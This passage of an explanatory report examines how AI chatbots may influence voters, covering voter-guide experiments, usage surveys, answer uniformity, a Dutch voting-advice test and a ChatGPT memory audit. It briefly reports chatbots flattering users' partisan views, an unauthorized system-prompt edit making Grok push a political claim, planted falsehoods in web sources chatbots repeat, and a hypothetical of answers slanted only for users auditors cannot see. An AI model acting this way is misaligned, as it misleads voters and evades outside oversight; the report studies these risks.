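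After the election, the researchers asked participants whether and how they had voted. They found no clear effect of BallotBot, but only 913 people answered, spread across three propositions, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The last column of the table gives the effect size that a study has about an 80% chance of detecting, which is 1.4 times its margin of error. The first row gives the stealth experiment's result for comparison.

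| Study | Outcome | Estimated effect | Margin of error | Smallest effect it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Hypothetical vote on UBI | 1 pp | 2.7 pp | 4 pp |
| BallotBot | Voted for president | −2.3 pp | 3.5 pp | 5 pp |
| BallotBot | Voted on the proposition | −0.7 pp | 4.5 pp | 6 pp |
| BallotBot | Yes to minimum wage | 1.0 pp | 11 pp | 16 pp |
| BallotBot | Yes to rent control | 8.6 pp | 13 pp | 19 pp |
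| BallotBot | Yes to tougher penalties | 9.0 pp | 12 pp | 18 pp |

The last three estimates all point toward a yes vote. Their average, weighted by precision, is nearly 6 points, plus or minus 7. That range includes no effect, but also effects larger than almost any in the research on television. Ash and colleagues had planned for 2,400 participants, which would still have been far too few to detect a 1-point change in an evenly split vote. That takes roughly 39,000 people in each group, unless the researchers can predict most votes from earlier answers.

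BallotBot and the guide contained the same information, so the experiment tested whether a chatbot is a better way to deliver it than the guide. It could not show whether learning about a proposition changes votes.

A larger experiment, with 2,474 voters, did report political effects. Researchers at Stanford University gave eligible voters in California and Texas an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and compared them with voters who used their preferred sources. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the chatbot's users became more willing to vote and less hostile to the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy views.

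The summary gives no effect sizes. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 6 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so it too could have missed a small change in support for one candidate. Its participants stated intentions, and people often intend to vote and then don't. The closer match between views and candidates could change many votes without helping either party.

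Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues, including Velez, found smaller shifts in political preferences when they tested a neutral chatbot on nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who belonged to no party. Macdonald (2026) reports that the chatbot improved participants' knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on others, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), the team's own paper, also describes weaker effects on votes and opinions of the parties than on knowledge. The largest of the team's three experiments had 2,000 participants. Even if they were divided into just two groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 4.4 points on an evenly split question,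 so the finding of little effect doesn't rule out a change of a few points.

Telling voters outright which party suits them may have more influence than explaining party positions. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied a non-AI questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with the parties' policies. In two experiments during Britain's 2024 general election, the questionnaire shifted people's party preferences toward its advice. A chatbot that ends its answer by recommending a party would do something similar.

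### Chatbots compared with internet search

Many people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have searched the internet. For them, the effect of switching to a chatbot depends on how its answers differ from what a search would have shown them, and it may be much smaller than the effect of either source alone.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the subjects with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and rated the statements again.

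After doing research, people believed true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. The 95% range for the difference runs from about a third less learning with a chatbot to about half more. Luettgau and colleagues call the difference practically zero, but that claim requires the whole range to fall within the band of effects they had defined in advance as negligible, and by their own description it extends past both ends. A modest advantage for either tool is still possible. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others.

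Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States. *AI chatbots and political learning* reports their two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help and generally about as much as people who used Google, although those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better.

In the British experiment, researching a subject changed participants' political opinions as well as their knowledge. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, and the shift was again nearly the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This comparison is less certain than the one for knowledge, and a chatbot could have moved people half as much as a search engine or about two thirds more. The result still matters for a whole electorate, because it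 shows that looking things up can move people's opinions in the same direction without anyone trying to persuade them. Much of a chatbot's apparent political influence might also have happened with a search engine.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs detectably more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This does not necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, where the same family of models moved opinion by several points, because the two kinds of study measured different things. The persuasive version took a side at random, so it may have pushed some people toward true statements and others away from them. These effects could cancel out in the main result, which averages over both sides.

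The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but warns that models change with each release. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their links, so a person who avoids chatbots may still read an AI's answer first. The British trials also left out models already known for a strong political bias, which Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge might change beliefs more.

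## How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Few chatbot conversations are about politics, and very few are requests for voting advice. In October 2026, about 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's midterm elections. Television news reaches many more people. But users seek voting advice more often in the contests voters know least about, and AI summaries in search results reach many people who never open a chatbot.

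### What Claude's users ask about

The most detailed usage records come from Anthropic, which analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. This broad category includes following the news, policy research for work or university, and dealing with government services. About 0.51% of conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

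The last figure is approximate, because 0.01% of a sample of 250,000 is at most 25 conversations. Given sampling error, the true share could be between about 0.006% and 0.015%. Even so, only about one election conversation in 50 included such a request.

On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share had risen about tenfold, while other political conversations stayed at roughly 5% of the total, so nearly all of the increase in political conversations came from the election.

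Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register to vote or where a candidate stood on an issue. A question about registration gives a slanted model little opportunity to influence the user's views, although a wrong answer could keep someone from voting. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial also rarely had a chance to argue for its position.

Elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's use in 2024 and just over 1% near the vote, according to Anthropic's summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. These figures include use by businesses that build on Claude, and they describe whole weeks rather than the busiest day. Interest has probably grown since then.

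### Why 0.5% and 5.75% can both be right

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and democracy, used a different set of Anthropic's data, from April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

The two analyses count different things. Free Systems used the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset which gives each conversation one main topic. If a nursing student asked for help with an essay on cuts to public health insurance, Anthropic's midterm analysis would count the conversation as touching on public policy, but the Index would probably count it as homework. The Index also has separate topics for geopolitics and news.

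The totals differ too. In the Index's June report, "Claude conversations" include both ordinary chats and those in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing office tasks to an AI (Anthropic, 2026). If Cowork tasks are seldom political, including them lowers the percentage. The 0.5% figure covers politics as a main topic, while the 0.51% in Anthropic's midterm analysis covers elections, so their near match is a coincidence.

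The broad count better reflects how often users could encounter slanted responses, since a chatbot can slant its help with an essay on health insurance as easily as its answer about a candidate. The narrow count is closer to how often people use a chatbot specifically to ask about politics.

Free Systems also examined what Claude produced in response to political requests. Claude gave an explanation in nearly half of these conversations, an analysis or summary in more than 20%, and advice or a recommendation in only 3%. The other responses could also influence people, because supplying information was the most persuasive way of arguing in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An explanation of a rent cap that left out its main drawback, for example, could affect a reader more than a plain recommendation.

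Elections lead people to discuss politics with chatbots more often. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The political share of conversations rose by about 0.1 percentage points more in the first group, an increase of roughly 20%. With only eight states, such a difference could arise by chance, so Free Systems repeated the comparison for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches about primaries had already increased in those eight states in April, the baseline month.

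### Judges and ballot measures

In judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity, users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh their options or to decide for them, Anthropic found. Reporters have heard similar accounts from voters. Several of those interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) relied on chatbots for local races with thin news coverage. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who faced a list of 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and finished filling it out in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent an hour, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election. Both appear in a New York Times article that the Philadelphia newspaper republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*

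These contests matter because voters have fewer other sources of information about them. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar judges may have no party labels and little news to go by, so a chatbot's answer could be most of what that voter knows. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaign contact had a larger effect on votes in ballot measures than in general elections.

A chatbot can therefore have more influence in such a contest without making the result worse. Yamil Velez told the Times that it matters what voters would do otherwise, and that few would spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. Some would presumably guess or leave that part of the ballot blank. But Velez also thinks current chatbots favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have already begun publishing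 material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

### From conversations to people

A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. If 100 users each have ten conversations a week, they have 4,000 in four weeks. If 0.51% of those concern an election, that is about 20 conversations. These could come from 20 different users, which is 20% of the group, or from five users who each asked four times, which is 5%.

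Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with one that sounds much larger from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew found that 15% of chatbot users were using chatbots for information about the midterms (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The number of conversations in the example is invented, but the two figures would be consistent if people had roughly that many.

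The same arithmetic does not explain the difference in requests for voting advice. Of the people using chatbots for election information, 40% (about 6% of all chatbot users) told Pew they had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. In the example, 0.01% of 4,000 conversations is 0.4 conversations, so at most 0.4% of users could have asked Claude whom to vote for. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since "how to choose" also covers asking to compare candidates on the issues a voter cares about. People also tend to ask more as a vote approaches, and Pew's survey was a few weeks later.

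Another possible reason is that Claude's users are not typical. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that 3.0% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week, while about half of adults use some chatbot. The most common subjects of Claude conversations include business operations, homework and promotional writing. People who mainly use a chatbot at home might ask about politics more often or less often.

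Free Systems notes that Google's ATLAS report on Gemini use does not isolate political conversations. It also described its own analysis as the first of how Americans use AI for politics, which suggests that OpenAI had not published a comparable breakdown for ChatGPT by then.

Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's figures either. In a pilot, researchers at Stanford and Oxford studied Claude conversations with the tool used for the September analysis, but Anthropic ran and paid for the analyses after its legal and privacy teams had reviewed them. The pilot also left out customers on business plans. Anthropic has an interest in showing that people rarely ask its model how to vote. The low share of conversations ending in advice in the Free Systems analysis supports that conclusion, but that analysis is only partly independent because Anthropic had already sorted the conversations into topics.

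### What the surveys count

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. The 40% estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections.

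The lower figure comes from Pew's October survey, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Pew's question covered only chatbots and only the 2026 elections. Other pollsters have asked about plans to use chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*), learning about politics in general (Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026)) and getting news (Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The table compares their results.

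| Survey | Date | People surveyed | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green (Pew) | October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | May 2026 | 1,892 registered US voters | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Haner (Pew) | August 2026 | US adults | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
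| Haner (Pew) | August 2026 | US adults | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 35% |
| Verasight | April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |

The wording of a survey can change these figures a lot. The two rows from Haner come from the same people answering the same question, but the share more than doubles when it includes those who answered "rarely". In an earlier Pew survey, in February, 13% said they used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who do something once or twice a year may say no when simply asked whether they do it, but choose "rarely" when it is offered.

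A broad question thus tends to produce a figure near 40%, but that figure is less plausible as the share of adults who have asked a chatbot about a particular election. If about half of adults use chatbots, 40% of all adults would be four out of five users, whereas Pew found 15% of users. The gap would be easier to explain if many respondents counted the AI summaries they see in search results.

Sampling also affects the results. Pew draws its panel at random from the whole population and interviews some members by telephone. The May survey recruited voters through online advertisements and text messages and questioned them all online, which probably brought in more people comfortable with chatbots. The May survey also asked about plans, which people don't always carry out. Stanford Impact Labs cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections, which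 is closer to the results from the narrower questions than to those from the broad ones.

Pew's 8% is probably too low for the election as a whole, because its survey ended on October 18, more than two weeks before the vote. Some people presumably first asked a chatbot in the final days, when Claude's election conversations increased. But most of that increase could have come from people who had already asked.

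In the survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. The most common purposes were finding candidates' positions (76% of those using chatbots this way) and checking claims heard elsewhere (71%). A chatbot that checks a claim from a television advertisement can weaken or strengthen the advertisement's effect. These percentages come from only 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 points.

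British figures are somewhat higher. For the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people about the week before the 2024 general election. As many as 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote. The British survey asked about any relevant political information in the final week, which may explain why its result is higher than Pew's even though Pew asked two years later. A general election may also attract more interest than American midterms because it decides who governs the country.

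### Compared with television news

Television still reaches far more people with news than chatbots do. In 2025, 32% of American adults often got news from television and 11% from radio, according to Pew figures in Fourreau's *Few Americans Turn to AI Chatbots for News* (2026). Only 2% often got news from chatbots that year. Haner reports that by August 2026 this had risen to 3%, and the share getting news from chatbots at least sometimes had risen from 9% to 15%. Only 1% of adults preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

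In 2025, television's regular news audience was about 16 times the size of chatbots'. This comparison exaggerates the difference in some respects. Television's 32% is divided among national networks, cable channels and local stations with different editors, while a few companies' models supply most chatbot answers, so a slant in one model could reach a larger share of its medium's audience than a slant in one channel. The chatbot figure also leaves out people who don't think of the answers they get as news, which may include someone who asks whether rent caps reduce construction.

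In other respects the comparison understates television's reach. Political advertisements appear during sports and entertainment programmes, so they also reach people who avoid the news. Pew's 8% includes anyone who asked a chatbot about an election just once, to fill out a ballot, while a regular television viewer may hear about the election every evening for months. But Free Systems warns against dismissing small percentages. Facebook executives used to point out that only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds was political, but many critics still thought it could affect elections because so many people used the service.

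### AI summaries in search results

Many more people see AI-written answers in search engines than ask chatbots for news. In August 2026, 77% of American adults said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy cautions that people may simply have become better at noticing the summaries. The figures cover searches on every subject, so they don't show how many people see summaries about politics.

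Felix Simon considers the difficulty of attracting attention the main obstacle to AI persuasion. AI summaries in search results partly avoid it, because searchers have to be interested in the subject but don't have to choose to ask an AI. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found in data from March 2025 that Google users who encountered a summary were less likely to click through to other websites. Some of them probably read nothing else on the subject.

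A model has much less opportunity to persuade in a summary than in a conversation. Searchers also have less reason to read the summary closely than the people Hackenburg and colleagues paid to read short AI-written messages. Someone checking when the polls close, for example, may read only one line.

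## Whether different users get the same political answers

AI models from different companies often give the same answer to an open question, and they agree with each other more than people do. It is less clear whether their political answers are as uniform. In a Dutch test, four chatbots recommended one of the same two parties to more than half of a varied set of voters. In an American audit a year later, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and its answers leaned very slightly toward each user's own party. Uniformity matters because most private answers must lean the same way to move an electorate in one direction.

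### How alike models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times. To compare the answers, the researchers used a program to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

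When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of these answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would be if the models had different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a proper baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a length and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original study's data to find a better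 baseline. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. The models repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of the original models, they found a river in 90%, weaving in only 3%, and many rarer images. This corrects the description, but 90% is still striking agreement. That agreement may not be unique to AI, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has yet collected a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a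 small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models' answers without embeddings by asking for one word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

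For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates surveyed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak first when listing trees. The gap is large, although the tasks differed because the students were listing as many examples as they could. In one clear exception, two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. People's answers partly reflect where they live, and models have no such circumstances.

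This agreement can arise without companies copying each other. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace it to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. They taught one model the format of a metaphor without any examples about time, and it still favoured comparing time to a river. It continued to do so after they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich. They studied metaphors rather than politics, but models trained on much the same text could also share a political slant that no company chose. If so, checking one chatbot's answer against another's would give a user less independent confirmation than it seems to.

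### Why similar answers need not mean similar advice

Embeddings mostly capture subject and wording. Two answers could list the same benefits and drawbacks of a rent cap but reach opposite conclusions about which are larger. Their embeddings would probably be very similar, yet the answers would push voters in opposite directions. Two other answers might have hardly a sentence in common but share a slant because both leave out the cap's main drawback. Uniform answers may also favour nobody, if each summarises both sides fairly.

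The census is also limited because a request to name a tree contains no information about the person making it, whereas political questions often do. Two voters who ask which party best matches their views should get different answers if their views differ. A useful test therefore has to vary the voter and check whether the advice changes as it should.

### The same two parties for different voters

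The Dutch data protection authority ran such a test before the country's election in October 2025. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared the advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles, although 200 for each of 15 parties would be 3,000. It adds that the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

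Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) says that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of first choices at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. Parodi and Sterling's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) notes that polls at the time gave the PVV 20% of the vote and the alliance 16%.

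The profiles did not mirror the electorate, so the polls are not the best comparison. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, an accurate adviser would have named the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA about 13% of the time. Even if the chatbots matched every profile for those two parties correctly, they must also have matched about half of the other parties' profiles to one of the two.

The authority's press release overstates this by saying that it happened regardless of what the user asked. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the chatbots had directed voters on the left to one party and voters on the right to another. The chatbots evidently responded to a voter's general direction but missed the differences between neighbouring parties. They almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the Farmer-Citizen Movement, even to voters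 whose views matched one of them exactly. Van der Burgt thinks a language model tends to pick whatever looks like a safe choice for that end of the spectrum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

Advice like this would do little to change the balance between left and right, but it could move many votes between parties on the same side, which matters in a country that always has coalition governments. It would not have this effect in a two-party race, because there is only one party to recommend on each side. The test used invented voters, and the authority did not estimate how many real voters had asked a chatbot for advice.

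### What ChatGPT's memory changes

In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. The users installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions from their accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times per account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers then had two AI models from different companies rate the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without indicating which answers had used memory.

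The repetition was necessary because the slant of ChatGPT's answers varies from one attempt to the next. The researchers measured this variation by comparing answers with the same memory setting. After subtracting it, they found a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between answers with memory and answers without. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

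These are standard deviations of the answers' ratings, not of voters' opinions, so the figure can't be compared with the effects of canvassing or AI persuasion. On the seven-point scale, 0.10 standard deviations is a little under a tenth of a point. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory widens the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans receive by less than a fifth of a point.

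Some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The other differences in slant seem to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. They call these results preliminary.

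The contrast with the Dutch test comes largely from the questions. The Dutch chatbots had to name parties, while ChatGPT could discuss the candidates without choosing one. The Dutch test also covered chatbots from four companies, and the American test came after another year of model releases. In the same week as the Princeton audit, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. ChatGPT rarely did so in the audit, but other chatbots or other ways of asking could produce recommendations.

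### Whether personalization breaks up a shared slant

Personalization makes answers less uniform, but an effect this small would barely change a slant that all users share. Suppose a model's answers would otherwise lean half a point toward the Democrats on the Princeton scale, and memory moves them 0.08 points toward each user's party. The answers would then lean Democratic by 0.58 points for Democrats and 0.42 points for Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the average would still be half a point. The effect of memory would have to be about six times as large before Republicans received neutral answers. If more of the users were Democrats, memory would slightly increase the average slant.

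Real conversations probably differ more than those in the audit, where every user in a given state sent the same wording. One person might ask how a rent cap would help tenants and another why rent caps always fail. A sycophantic model would agree with both, and could do so again as each conversation continued. Switching memory off also doesn't make ChatGPT treat everyone identically, because it often still has access to a user's name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures the effect of memory fairly well, but not the total variation in political answers between users.

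Sycophancy and a shared slant can also occur in the same answer. A chatbot might agree with a user that rents are too high and then mention only one of the possible remedies. The user would notice the agreement more easily than the slant.

### How one change reaches many users

Companies give their commercial chatbots standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that users normally don't see. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude's system prompt includes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A company could also use a system prompt to introduce a political slant.

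In May 2025, Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa. xAI attributed them to an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

People noticed the edit to Grok quickly because it was replying to users in public posts on the social network X, where anyone could see that something was wrong and take a screenshot. The same edit to a chatbot that people use privately could have reached as many users, with far fewer people seeing each answer. A subtler edit might have gone unreported for much longer.

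A model can also reach voters through other organizations' websites. In February 2026, Dutch newspapers and broadcasters reported that AI voting aids for the coming municipal elections were misleading voters, in one case by recommending parties that were not standing. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) includes the interior minister's reply to questions in parliament. One of the aids, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator had since taken it offline. The minister said that such tools remained unreliable even with very strict instructions, and that no Dutch body had the power to act against them. People who use a site like keus.nl and then check its advice with Claude may not realize that both answers come from the same model.

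Campaigns can't edit a chatbot's system prompt, but they can change the web pages it reads. This gives them many opportunities to influence its answers, because chatbots now look up most election questions. When Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 questions about the midterms, the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them.

Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for left-leaning American campaigns, collected lessons from strategists who had monitored chatbots during California's June primary. Chatbots that searched the web picked up breaking news within hours. Without a search, some described a candidate's 2020 presidential run but missed that he was now running for governor. The chatbots' sources included local nonprofit newsrooms, Ballotpedia profiles and public Facebook posts. They constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements,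 but only one of the four candidates for governor the strategists tracked had submitted one.

For the other three, a few hours of writing might have changed what several companies' chatbots told voters, whereas the edit at xAI affected only Grok. Higher Ground Labs advises campaigns to fill such sources with accurate, detailed material. It has a financial interest in campaigns wanting help with this, and it offers no test of how much the practice changes answers or votes. Opponents can read the same pages and add their own, so this influence is closer to ordinary campaigning than to a hidden instruction.

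Company rules mostly don't address attempts to influence the sources chatbots use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertisements in ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's products for mass-produced campaign messages. Neither rule stops a candidate from writing a better Ballotpedia entry, or someone else from planting a falsehood on a page that chatbots rely on, as with the fake video about a Texas Senate candidate that Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated.

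### What the companies' tests measure

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how evenly the model treats requests that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the test questions, so others can repeat the test. OpenAI also tests for political bias and says that ChatGPT should be objective by default, but OpenAI's election statement gives no scores.

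A score of 95% does not show whether the other 5% cancels out or favours one side. This kind of test could also miss the problem suggested by the Dutch result. Chatbots that send left-leaning voters to one large party and right-leaning voters to another treat the two sides alike, so they could score well on left-right balance while giving bad advice to supporters of a dozen other parties. Equal treatment also does not guarantee accuracy, because two equally long and respectful answers can each leave out something important.

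Anthropic's description of its test does not mention memory, so it is unclear whether the scores would hold for someone who has discussed politics with Claude for a year. In the Princeton audit, memory made a small difference for ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy is to keep ChatGPT objective "with the user in control", which leaves open how far it should adapt to a user who plainly wants agreement.

### What outsiders can observe

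Anyone can record a television broadcast and see what its whole audience received. Nobody outside the company can see what a chatbot tells all its users, but auditors can ask it their own questions for very little money. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment raised universal basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations. An auditor who held 90 similar conversations with it would have had about a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

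A slight slant is harder to detect than a stray topic. An auditor needs about 1,600 answers from each of two versions of a chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations between them. A computer can collect these quickly, whereas a survey of 3,200 people takes money and time. Chatbots' answers can also be fairly stable. When Parikh repeated 31 of the one-word requests after about three months, the answers of 41 models had changed no more than chance would explain. If political answers are as stable, a sudden change in them should stand out.

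Auditors may not get the same answers as users. Many send questions through the connection that companies provide for programmers, which can lack the consumer product's system prompt, search tools and memory. A new account has the system prompt and search tools but no history. If a company slanted answers only for users its chatbot had identified as undecided, test accounts could still get neutral answers. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but ordinary test accounts would be unlikely to detect it.

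Using volunteers' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, solves the problem of memory. But the researchers wrote the questions, so the method doesn't show what people ask when nobody is studying them. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it. Donated chat histories would include people's own questions, but people willing to donate them probably differ from those who aren't, and they may leave out their most personal conversations.

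Only the AI companies have records of nearly all conversations, and they choose what to publish. This may work well enough if a slant is accidental, since a company has some reason to find and fix it, but a company that slanted its answers deliberately would have both the best evidence of it and the most reason to withhold that evidence.

Past chatbot answers can also be harder to recover than past broadcasts. A historian can watch a campaign advertisement from 1964, but once a company replaces a model, an auditor who did not save its answers may have no way to get them. A campaign against the rent cap could find out in an afternoon how the main chatbots usually answer questions about it, but it would need help from the voters or the companies to learn what particular voters read last month.

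## Whether people who consult the same model grow more alike

Because different models tend to give similar answers, people who rely on them may grow more alike. Experiments support this fairly well for writing and less well for ideas. The evidence on political opinions is mixed. Slanted models have moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, which changes the average opinion but doesn't necessarily bring the two sides closer. Chatbots that give people new information often narrow their differences, while chatbots told to agree with every user can widen them.

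Homogenization means a fall in the variety of what people write or believe, and it can take different forms. Suppose 100 residents use the same chatbot to write to a newspaper about the rent cap. Their letters might share phrases but make different arguments. They might make the same arguments, all discussing construction and none discussing repairs, but still disagree about the cap. Or they might all reach the same conclusion, which is the only one of these forms that would directly change the vote.

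In a review of the research, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that language models threaten the variety of language, perspective and reasoning. However, much of their evidence on perspective concerns the opinions models produce rather than those users hold.

### Writing and ideas

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' essays more like the Americans', with fewer regional details, such as rituals. The convergence was uneven because the suggestions favoured Western styles.

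The amount of homogenization depends on the model. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that the similarity among essays written with an AI assistant depended on how varied that assistant's suggestions were.

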